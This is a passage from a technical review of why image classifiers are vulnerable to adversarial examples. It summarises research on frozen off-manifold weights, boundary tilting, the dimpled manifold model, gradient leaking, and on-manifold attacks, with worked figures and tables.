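Real data are rarely perfectly flat, so suppose y is random noise with standard deviation σ. The average loss then includes a term ½σ²w₂², and each training step multiplies w₂ by 1 − ησ². With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, w₂ takes about 69,000 steps to halve, while the error in w₁ halves in about seven. He et al. prove that the time needed also grows as 1/σ² in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions.

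On CIFAR-10, a linear model would correct its weights about 250 times more slowly, on average, in the 2,856 low-variance PCA directions than in the 216 leading ones.

With limited data, even unlimited training may not remove the normal weights, because the noise will correlate with the labels by chance and the model will fit that correlation. He et al. show that with N examples, the best-fitting normal weights can be of order 1/(σ√N), so if the noise is halved, keeping the weights the same size takes four times as much data. Halving the squared change in output off the manifold takes twice as much data for a linear network, but the rates they fitted in experiments imply five to six times as much for a typical ReLU network.

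### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe the same weakness in terms of the decision boundary. In the two-variable example, the boundary for the weights (1, 2) crosses the horizontal axis at an angle of 27°. For the weights (1, 10), the angle is 6° and the boundary is 0.1 from each data point. Both boundaries classify the data perfectly. If the data do not vary in the direction of the tilt, a boundary can lie at any angle to them, short of parallel, without changing any point's predicted label.

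Tilting the classifier still changes very few labels when the data vary slightly off the manifold. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 along the manifold and 10⁻⁶ in the direction of the tilt. Increasing the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the manifold from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of points, but divides a typical point's distance to the boundary by about six.

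To measure tilt on real images, they compared each linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The deviation angle is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. If the boundary passes midway between the class averages, the boundary's distance from each class average is proportional to the cosine of this angle.

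They then trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which find the boundary with the widest gap between classes, to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. As they weakened the regularization, the deviation angle rose from 4° to 83°. By the cosine rule, that would bring the boundary about eight times closer to the class averages. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization, so the most tilted classifiers were overfitted.

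The weakly regularized SVMs tilted along directions of small but non-zero variance, where slight differences between images helped to separate difficult training examples. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, and Tanay and Griffin found no tilt along directions in which the images had no variance, so the tilt did not come from leftover starting weights.

Tanay and Griffin showed this more clearly with a toy problem. Each image had a noisy left half and a right half that was black for one class and white for the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM that had to classify every training image correctly had a deviation angle of 87°, while one that was allowed some errors had an angle of 3°.

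L2 regularization counters both leftover weights and overfitting, but it has to apply to weights on the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin also trained an SVM on handwritten digits after PCA whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. The rescaling hugely amplified directions with almost no variance. The SVM had a test error of 1.5%, yet perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its predictions.

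Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear form of tilting explains adversarial examples in deep networks. Their main evidence was that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers and deep networks are both faint and resemble random noise. A proof for nonlinear networks came later.

### A lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed and colleagues proved that leftover weights give a ReLU network a large normal gradient. They studied a network with a single output, whose sign is the predicted class:

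$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$$

Their assumptions are:

- The training inputs lie on a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space. There are ℓ directions normal to it.
- The hidden layer has m neurons. Each entry of the weight vectors wᵢ starts as an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance 1/d.
- Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random. These weights stay fixed, so only the first layer learns.
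- Training uses ordinary or stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, without regularization.

Let x₀ be any point on the subspace, and let k be the number of neurons active there. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the normal part of the output's input gradient satisfies

$$\|\text{normal part of } \nabla_x N(x_0)\|_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

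For one training input x, the update to wᵢ is a multiple of x if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. Every x lies in the subspace, so every update does too, and training never changes the part of wᵢ normal to the subspace.

The input gradient at x₀ is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k active neurons. Its normal part is therefore a sum of k random vectors that training has not changed, each divided by √m and given a random sign. Each of its ℓ coordinates has variance k/(md), so its expected squared length is kℓ/(md). When ℓ is large, the squared length rarely falls below half its expected value, which gives the 2 in the bound.

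Since x₀ has no normal component, the normal weights don't affect which neurons are active there. This matters because the argument would fail if the active neurons were those with unusual normal weights.

Suppose the input has the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, and the data occupy 216 of them, leaving ℓ = 2,856. If half the neurons are active, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2{,}856}{2\times 3{,}072}} \approx 0.48$$

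The typical value is 0.68, and the chance of falling below 0.48 is less than 1 in 10⁷⁷. Only the fraction of active neurons matters, not the width of the network.

The full gradient at x₀ includes this normal part, so its L2 norm is also at least 0.48. The gradient norm therefore reflects this sensitivity, even though it lies entirely outside the data manifold. In other settings the norm can miss such sensitivity, for example when the slope becomes steep only some distance from the data.

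Whether 0.48 is large depends on the output and the scale of the input. If each pixel value is about 1 in magnitude, the image has an L2 norm of about 55. If the output is 1 and the slope stays constant up to the boundary, an attacker using only normal directions needs a perturbation with a norm of at most 2.1, or 4% of the image's norm.

However, outputs may be larger than 1. Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops once the smallest output among the training points reaches about log² d, which is far below √d in high dimensions. This argument is weak for CIFAR-10, where log² d is 64 and √d is 55. In several of their experiments, they stopped training when the smallest output reached 0.1 or 0.3.

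### From a large gradient to an adversarial example

A steep slope at x₀ may level off before the output changes sign, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that an adversarial example exists. When the output at x₀ is positive, they construct the perturbation by adding up the normal weights of all neurons with negative uᵢ, subtracting those of all neurons with positive uᵢ, and scaling the result.

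The perturbation changes the input to each neuron in two ways. The neuron's own normal weights contribute an amount proportional to their squared length, about ℓ/d, which raises the input to neurons with negative uᵢ and lowers the input to the others. The normal weights of the other neurons contribute random terms that total around √(ℓm)/d, which is smaller than the neuron's own contribution if ℓ is much larger than m. The active neurons with negative uᵢ then lower the output, and no other neuron can raise it. A large enough perturbation makes the output negative.

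This perturbation does not follow the gradient, which includes only the neurons active at x₀. The same direction works against every point on the subspace, with its sign flipped when the output is negative.

The proof requires

$$\ell \ge 32\,(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$$

With d = 3,072 and ℓ = 2,856, the right-hand side is about 2,730 for eight hidden neurons and 3,181 for nine, so the theorem covers only networks with up to eight. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the theorem would require about 67,000 normal directions to cover even a network with 100 hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of their proof. The lower bound on the gradient does not depend on this condition.

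The guaranteed size of the perturbation is also loose. It is at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x₀). If they make up a quarter of all neurons, the limit is 47 times the output. For an output of 1, this is almost the length of the whole image, whereas the gradient suggested a distance of about 2. For networks of realistic size, the theory therefore proves that the normal gradient is large, but the evidence that small perturbations can exploit it has to come from experiments.

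### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the normal weights keep their starting values, smaller starting values should help. Melamed and colleagues prove an upper bound on the normal gradient when each starting weight has standard deviation β:

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

The standard choice, β = 1/√d, gives an upper bound of 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 dimensions with half the neurons active. Reducing β to 1/(d√2), which is 78 times smaller, lowers the bound to 0.012.

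Researchers tested how the size of the starting weights affects robustness in three-layer networks. They trained some networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and others on handwritten digits reduced to 32 PCA components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace and for unrestricted attacks. They had almost no effect on attacks confined to the data subspace, as one would expect if training determines the weight components within that subspace regardless of their starting values.

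L2 regularization multiplies the normal weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, as in the two-variable example. After T steps, this has the same effect on the normal gradient as multiplying the starting weights by (1 − ηλ)^T. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common settings for image classifiers, a 78-fold reduction takes about 87,000 steps, or 223 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Many training runs are about that long, but they usually reduce the step size during training, which also slows the decay. Ordinary weight decay may therefore remove much, but not all, of the leftover weight.

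In He and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay (a larger λ) made ReLU networks more stable in the normal directions but raised both training and test loss. *Minnorm training* (2018) instead proposes finding the smallest weights that fit the data. In deep linear networks, this method removed the weights in the frozen subspace, so test error no longer depended on the scale of the starting weights.

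### Deeper networks

He et al. extend the argument to ReLU networks of any depth in which every layer is trained. The derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is the input value that the weight multiplies, times a signal from the later layers. If the input has no normal component, the derivative in the normal directions is zero regardless of the later layers.

They illustrated this with a handwritten-digit classifier that had 98.1% test accuracy. They changed its first-layer weights along the direction in which the training images varied least, and this had no visible effect on the output for a real image. The output changed only when they also moved the image in that direction.

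The later layers do change how much the frozen weights matter. Suppose the linear model has a second layer that multiplies its score by a:

$$f(x,y) = a\,(w_1x + w_2y)$$

If a, w₁ and w₂ all start at 0.5, training on the same two points raises a and w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the normal slope, a·w₂, doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If a and w₁ start at 2 instead, they fall to 1 and the normal slope halves. He et al. prove that, under some conditions, deep linear networks behave the same way. Small starting weights are a less reliable remedy in deep networks because training can increase the normal slope as it fits the data.

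For deep ReLU networks, He and colleagues prove only an upper limit on how much the output can change in normal directions. The limit grows with the frozen weights and with the product of the norms of the later layers' weight matrices, so a deep network could amplify the frozen weights, but they do not prove that it will. Melamed and colleagues trained a five-layer network on seven points along a line in the plane and found a boundary close to the data. Either smaller starting weights or L2 regularization made the boundary almost perpendicular to the line.

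### Training for longer, and data in clusters

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that untrained weights are not the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so with unlimited training the weights keep growing. In the limit, the direction of each neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, and the part normal to the data manifold, which training doesn't change, becomes negligible. Real training stops long before this limit, and Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights still matter in practice.

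They propose a cause that would remain in the limit. In their model, the data form several low-dimensional clusters, each shifted by its own random offset. The offset is constant within a cluster, so it is mostly normal to the directions in which that cluster varies. But it differs between clusters, so the network can use it to tell them apart, and an attacker can imitate the offsets of the other class. As the number of normal directions grows, the L∞ perturbation needed to change the prediction tends to zero, while the L2 perturbation levels off.

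Because these normal weights come from the data, smaller starting weights and weight decay should help less. Both helped only slightly in Haldar and colleagues' simulations. The mechanism Haldar and colleagues describe is closer to Tanay and Griffin's tilting along low-variance directions than to weights left over from initialization.

They also tested the effect of extra normal directions on real images. Photographs of dogs and churches became easier to attack under an L∞ budget as the resolution rose from 64 to 320 pixels per side, although clean accuracy stayed near 99%. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because an L∞ attacker gains from extra pixels anyway. More convincing evidence comes from a test on handwritten digits, where adding a plain grey border made L2 attacks easier too. The border carries no information, and an L2 budget does not grow with the number of pixels.

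Small starting weights also offer no general protection against attacks within the data subspace. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) discusses an earlier proof that, for data in K subclasses, two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable to perturbations of order 1/√K, whatever their starting weights. The paper conjectures, with supporting experiments, that training with a modified activation function, pReLU, and suitable starting weights produces a more robust network.

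### Curved manifolds

The frozen-weight argument applies only to directions outside the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. If the manifold is curved, some directions normal to it lie inside that subspace. On a circle in the plane, for example, the direction normal to the data at one point is tangent to the data at another, so training constrains the weights in every direction within the plane. If the circle lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the other 3,070 directions are still frozen. Natural images probably vary at least slightly in every direction, which leaves few or no directions exactly frozen.

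Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when training produces a network with a small adversarial perturbation normal to a general curved manifold. Shamir and colleagues propose an answer based on experiments, the dimpled manifold model, in which the decision boundary stays close to the data and bends gently around them.

He and colleagues consider reducing sensitivity off the manifold by adding random noise to the training inputs only in the normal directions. This teaches the network to give each nearby off-manifold point the same output as the closest point on the manifold. If the manifold is curved, the noise has to be small enough for that closest point to be unique. The normal directions of real images are unknown, so in practice one has to add noise in every direction. The noise then also moves images along the manifold while their labels stay the same, which reduces accuracy.

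## Do real adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

Steep slopes in directions normal to the data manifold give an attacker an easy way to change a prediction, but they do not show that real attacks use those directions. In measurements on images, most of a typical adversarial perturbation points away from the manifold, but so does most of a random vector, because nearly all directions in pixel space are normal to the manifold. The off-manifold share was larger for adversarial perturbations than for random vectors in only some of the tests.

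### Why gradients might point away from the data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a short argument. Suppose training has made the loss constant on the manifold around an image x, and let γ(t) be any smooth path along the manifold that passes through x at t = 0. The loss does not change along the path, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}L(\gamma(t))\Big|_{t=0} = \nabla_x L(x)\cdot\gamma'(0) = 0$$

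Since γ′(0) can be any tangent direction, the loss gradient has no tangent component. If the gradient is nonzero, it is normal to the manifold, so an attack that follows it leaves the manifold.

The argument requires the margin itself to be nearly constant along the manifold, which may be true deep inside a class but not on the way to another class. Saturation can make the loss look flat along the manifold even when the margin varies, but with two classes it shrinks the tangent and normal parts of the loss gradient by the same factor. If the loss were exactly zero at x, the whole gradient would vanish, including its normal part, because zero is the lowest value cross-entropy can take. In practice the loss is small and varies slightly.

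Shamir and colleagues make a related claim about the decision boundary. In their dimpled manifold model, training first brings the boundary close to the manifold in a fast clinging phase, then bends it gently around the training examples in a slower dimpling phase. If the manifold is a horizontal sheet, the boundary becomes a second sheet that almost coincides with it, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

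They explain that the boundary moves towards the data in the clinging phase because training pulls it towards misclassified images, while correctly classified images exert little pull the other way. If the boundary starts above the manifold, one class is on the wrong side, and training pulls the boundary down. If it starts below, training pulls it up.

Steep normal slopes make the dimpling easier. Let x be the position along the manifold, z the height above it and h(x) the height of the boundary, and suppose the network's score is

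$$f(x,z) = s\,\big(z - h(x)\big)$$

On the manifold, z is zero and the score is −s·h(x). To give one class a score of 1 and the other −1, the boundary must pass 1/s below the first and 1/s above the second. With s = 1, the dimples must be 1 deep. With s = 20, they need only be 0.05 deep, but an attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image only 0.05. The gradient is (−s·h′(x), s), so its norm is at least s, and measuring it at a data point does reveal this weakness.

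Shamir and colleagues tested the model on small networks trained on points along a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. The decision boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs and then bent to fit the labels. By the end of training, the gradients at the data points were almost perpendicular to the line or sheet.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This drop is weaker evidence, because the distance also falls if slopes steepen in tangent directions.

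### Perturbations compared with chance

Shamir and colleagues tested which directions attacks use on real images. They ran PGD with an L2 budget and used the tangent space of an autoencoder to split each perturbation into a tangent part and a normal part. They then applied the tangent part alone and measured how much it changed the gap between the scores of the wrong and correct classes, compared with the full perturbation. They also ran versions of PGD that projected every step onto the tangent directions or onto the normal directions.

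A random gradient gives a baseline for these results. With k tangent directions out of n, a random vector is about √(n/k) times as long as its tangent part. If the score gap is linear and its gradient is a random vector, the best L2 attack follows the gradient, and the tangent part contributes k/n of the effect. An attacker restricted to tangent directions has to move √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one, while an attacker restricted to normal directions has to move only 1–2% farther.

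| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent directions, out of all directions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of tangent part: chance | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of tangent part: measured | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Tangent part's share of the effect: chance | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Tangent part's share of the effect: measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
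| Distance needed by tangent-only attack, relative to unrestricted: chance | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Distance needed by tangent-only attack, relative to unrestricted: measured | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance needed by normal-only attack, relative to unrestricted: measured | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Attacks that ignore the manifold need almost no extra distance, while attacks that stay on it need about four to six times the distance. A linear function with a random gradient would give similar results, so these figures alone are not strong evidence that networks are especially weak in normal directions. The length and distance ratios exceed what chance predicts only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, attacks use the tangent directions considerably more than chance predicts. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because a linear classifier can already separate MNIST well.

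The large number of normal directions may therefore explain most of the result. The weakness is still just as useful to an attacker, but near-chance results are evidence against the stronger claim that training steers gradients towards the normal directions. They are also roughly what we would expect if the weights in those directions keep their random starting values.

The autoencoders' reconstruction errors are another reason for doubt. The average L2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.9, while an unrestricted attack had to move an image only 0.30. On ImageNet, the distances were 38.8 and 0.15. The reported mean squared errors imply smaller reconstruction distances, about 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on ImageNet, but even these exceed the attack distances. An approximate manifold that misses an image by more than the length of the attack may have the wrong tangent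 directions there.

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was also trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder only on goldfish and white sharks. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder may therefore lack directions that lead from a plane to a bird or a ship, which would make tangent-only attacks look harder than they are.

Still, the autoencoders seem to capture something real, because the tangent parts of the perturbations often made visual sense, while the normal parts looked like noise. When an attack changed the prediction from 8 to 2, the tangent part darkened the strokes that closed the loops of the 8. When an attack changed it from plane to ship, the tangent part coloured the ground blue, like the sea.

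### A manifold known exactly

Stutz and colleagues avoided the approximation by building a dataset called FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Because they generated every image from known parameters, they could search for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. They kept the letter and font fixed and varied only the transformation.

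The closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, and its distance from the adversarial example was about the length of the perturbation, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at right angles. However, the transformation has only six parameters and an image has 784 pixels, so even a random perturbation would have about 99.6% of its length in the normal directions.

They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a larger dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the space spanned by 50 similar images. A random perturbation would have about 97% of its length outside that space. Both experiments confirm that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but neither shows that attacks move in the normal directions more than chance would predict.

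### Gradient leaking

Dividing directions only into tangent and normal also hides differences among the normal ones. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, Li, Cheng and colleagues ranked directions using PCA and measured how much of the loss gradient's squared length lay in the leading ones. They call it "gradient leaking" when the gradient points mostly away from the manifold. The table divides their CIFAR-10 results into three bands.

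| PCA directions | Share of image variation | Share of gradient: chance | Share of gradient: DenseNet | Share of gradient: Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 96.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 301–800 | 2.6% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| 801–3,072 | 0.6% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

Both networks use the leading 300 directions about half as much as chance predicts. They make up for this in the middle band, where images vary by a small but not negligible amount, rather than in the directions where images barely vary. The gradient therefore "leaks" off the manifold more than chance predicts if the manifold is cut off at 300 directions, but not if it is cut off at 800. Heavy use of the middle band fits Tanay and Griffin's account, in which classifiers tilt along low-variance directions that help to separate the classes.

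On ImageNet, by contrast, the leading PCA directions held more of the gradient than chance would predict. For four ordinarily trained networks, the leading 400 directions, about 0.3% of the total for 224 × 224 images, held 1.1–2.1% of the gradient's squared length. The leading 6,351 directions, about 4% of the total, held between 33% and 63%.

Li and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbations that an iterative L2 attack found on CIFAR-10. These perturbations were spread across the PCA directions in almost the same way as the gradients, so the gradient at the data point is a good guide to the direction of the attack.

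The timing of the leaking does not fit the dimpled manifold model well. If the boundary first became parallel to the manifold and only later bent around the examples, the share of the gradient along the manifold should start low and then rise. In both CIFAR-10 networks, the share in the leading PCA directions was instead highest after one epoch and then declined. This evidence is not decisive, because a flat PCA subspace approximates a curved manifold poorly.

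### Changing the direction of the gradient

If leaking causes vulnerability, reducing the leaking should make networks more robust. Li and colleagues tested this by projecting the training images onto their leading PCA directions. In some runs they also added strong noise along the next ten directions, so that the network could not rely on them. They left the test images unchanged. The table shows results for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, and for a network trained with TRADES.

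| Training | Clean error | Mean loss gradient norm | Share of gradient in leading 300 directions | Mean distance to adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 0.248 | 4% | 0.090 |
| 800 directions | 7.0% | 0.123 | 24% | 0.160 |
| 800 directions, with noise | 8.8% | 0.140 | 46% | 0.208 |
| 300 directions | 11.7% | 0.075 | 71% | 0.256 |
| 300 directions, with noise | 16.5% | 0.060 | 94% | 0.308 |
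| TRADES | 21.2% | 0.009 | 42% | 0.664 |

The strongest version more than tripled the distance to the nearest adversarial example the attack found, but it also nearly tripled the clean error. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the gradient's direction than on its norm. However, the norm still tracks most of the improvement. Across the first five networks, the distance is roughly inversely proportional to the norm, which we would expect if the training mainly removed the part of the gradient normal to the manifold.

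Adding noise in the 800-direction case is an exception. It raised the gradient norm by 14%, which suggests less robustness, but the distance grew by 30%. The direction of the gradient predicts this change correctly but fails for TRADES, which is twice as robust as the strongest PCA version despite having a much smaller share of its gradient in the leading directions.

A comparison of eight ImageNet networks gives similarly limited support for using direction alone. The square root of the gradient's share in the leading 400 directions explained 94% of the variation in mean attack distance, and the reciprocal of the gradient norm explained 90%. The direction measure explained 88% when it included 1,241 directions and 32% when it included 6,351. Much of the fit came from two adversarially trained networks. Without them, the norm explained 31% and the 400-direction measure explained 60%, but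 the 60% figure depends heavily on a single network.

Those two networks had about 15% of their gradient's squared length in the leading 400 directions, far more than the ordinary ones. The dimpled manifold model could explain this. Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, because the boundary has to pass beyond the perturbed images as well as the originals. In the formula above, the steepness of the boundary, |h′(x)|, is the tangent part of the gradient divided by the normal part. Deeper dimples of the same width have steeper sides, so the tangent part is larger relative to the normal part.

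### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Images that stay on the manifold can also fool a network. Stutz and colleagues encoded an image into a short list of numbers, changed those numbers to raise the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. To keep the true label the same, they trained a separate image generator for each class. The resulting images had meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

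They argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors, since they are realistic images that the network misclassifies. To check this, they trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. This relationship was clear for FONTS and EMNIST and weaker for images of clothing, where the generators were less accurate. The success of ordinary attacks barely depended on test error, except in adversarially trained networks.

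More training data can improve robustness on the data manifold while doing little for robustness off it. We would expect this if data on the manifold provide no information about the directions normal to the manifold.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found much stronger on-manifold attacks in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They ran PGD on the inputs to an image generator and compared this with ordinary PGD on pixels. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

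| Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, with pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, with generator attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial, with both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Defending against one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other, so the two seem to exploit different weaknesses. The figures do not show which weakness is greater, because the attacks had different budgets. The pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, while the generator attack could change each number in the generator's input by up to 0.1, which can alter the pixels far more. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images are not close to the originals. A small gradient norm is weak evidence of robustness to such large changes, even if they stay on the manifold.

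They then ran a fairer comparison, in which every attack had an L2 budget on pixels but could use only some PCA directions. On an ordinarily trained Wide-ResNet, with equal budgets, attacks in the leading 500 directions reduced accuracy to 12% and attacks in the last 500 reduced it to 22%, so the leading directions were more dangerous. For an adversarially trained network, the paper reports accuracies of 58.7% and 66.4% with 1,000 directions in each group, but contradicts itself about which figure belongs to which group.

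This and the gradient leaking results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In Li and colleagues' Wide-ResNet, the gradient's component in the leading 300 directions had 5.6% of the gradient's squared length, or 24% of its length. If the network is nearly linear, an attacker restricted to those directions has to move about 4.2 times as far. The unrestricted distance was 0.113, so the restricted attacker needs about 0.48, just within the L2 budget of 0.5 that Xiao and colleagues used in adversarial training. An attack along the manifold can therefore succeed even when the gradient points mostly off it.

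The comparison also leaves out the middle principal components, where Li and colleagues found the gradient overrepresented. An off-manifold attacker could use all 2,572 directions beyond the leading 500, not just the last 500.

### Dimples or fragile features?

The best-known alternative to the geometric accounts comes from a 2019 paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. On this view, images contain fragile features, patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the class. An ordinary network learns to use these features to classify real images, and an attacker changes them. Adversarial examples would therefore not come from directions that training neglected.

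The main evidence is an experiment. In a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole, the researchers train a network and use it to turn every training image into an adversarial example of the other class. They then train a new network on only these altered images, labeling every picture that looks like a cat "guacamole" and every picture that looks like guacamole "cat". The new network still classifies many ordinary test images correctly. According to the fragile-features account, the attack added real but invisible guacamole features to the cats, and the new network learned from them.

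Shamir and colleagues explain the result with dimples. Suppose the manifold is at height 0 and the first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole images, with the cat side on top. The attack moves cats down to −2ε and guacamole images up to 2ε. The new network has to put the altered cats, now labelled guacamole, below its boundary. If its dimples are also ε deep, the boundary passes at −2ε + ε = −ε there. By the same reasoning, it passes at 2ε − ε = ε near the altered guacamole images. These are the same heights as in the first network, so real cats, at height 0, are again on the cat side.

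The two accounts are less opposed than they seem. Shamir and colleagues call them complementary and associate normal directions with fragile features. But a feature can only predict the labels of real images if those images vary along it, at least slightly. The PCA results suggest that they often do, because a disproportionate share of the gradient lies in directions where the images vary by a small but measurable amount. The dimple account would fit better if the gradient were concentrated in directions where the images don't vary at all.

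The dimpled manifold model also does not explain why transfer attacks often work between networks with different designs and training data. Shamir and colleagues list this as the main unsolved problem for their model and hope the common shape of the manifold will help explain it. Predictive features shared by the networks would explain it more directly.

### How far class regions extend

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the regions that networks assign to each class, beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the data. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it by gradient steps until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images spread across, using the participation ratio, the same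 formula that Roy and colleagues used to count sensitive inputs. Here it is the square of the sum of the images' variances along the PCA directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. The ratio equals 1 if the images vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of CIFAR-10's pixel space.

For an ordinary Wide-ResNet, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, it exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a prompt of random letters gave a similar result to "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower participation ratios had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples arise because each class fills so much of the input space that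 every image is close to every class.

Networks confidently classify an enormous number of noise images, which is strong evidence that class regions extend far beyond the data manifold. The participation ratio is harder to interpret. If a network's confidence varies continuously, the region above 90% contains a small ball around each of its points, so it has the full 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust. The ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and the samples start as noise that spreads in every direction. If the network is fragile, a small change to the noise is enough to produce a confident classification, so the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays high. The link between the ratio and robustness may therefore partly reflect how far the search moved the samples from the starting noise.

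Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a simplified model in which each class region is an ellipsoid at a random position. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its typical squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks need perturbations of a few tenths at most. The model reproduces the trend but overestimates the size of adversarial perturbations.

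In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the closest point on the decision boundary to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. These results count against the idea that adversarial examples sit in small, isolated pockets.

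If each boundary were flat, the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 could account for at most nine perpendicular directions that lead to a boundary, because each boundary has only one direction of steepest approach. Paiton and colleagues found up to 50, so the boundaries must curve, and the gradients at the data point cannot describe them all. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther away and made them flatter. The study does not separate tangent from normal directions, so its results do not show whether the close boundaries lie in tangent or normal directions.

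### Vision-language models

In models that process images and text together, researchers have found a similar departure from clean data in the internal representations instead of in pixel space. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that such a model computes to represent its inputs. In a version of CLIP, the embeddings of attacked images had more of their length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, likewise reports that attacks tend to push internal representations towards directions that the next layer greatly weakens.

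An embedding can leave its usual region even if the image stays close to the data manifold, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether attacked images leave the manifold. An attack may also not need to move the embedding out of its usual region. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues detected attacked images by the distance from their embeddings to the nearest clean ones. On two image-text datasets, and for two versions of CLIP, this distance was larger for an attacked image than for a clean one at least 99.5% of the time. When the attacker also tried to keep the distance small, the figure fell to between 60% and 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second score, based on the local dimension of the embeddings, mostly held up better.

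## When does the gradient norm miss vulnerability outside the manifold?

The full input gradient at a data point includes sensitivity to steps off the data manifold. If a score changes by 0.1 per unit of distance along the manifold and by 1 per unit in a normal direction, the L2 norm of its gradient is √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005, and nearly all of that comes from the normal direction. The norm misses off-manifold vulnerability only if the measurement leaves out the normal directions, if the steep slope begins some distance from the data point, or if averaging dilutes it. The norm can also measure robustness accurately without showing how much of the slope lies in normal directions.

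| What goes wrong | Evidence in trained networks |
|---|---|
| The measurement covers only tangent directions | Gradient measurements and attacks both show it |
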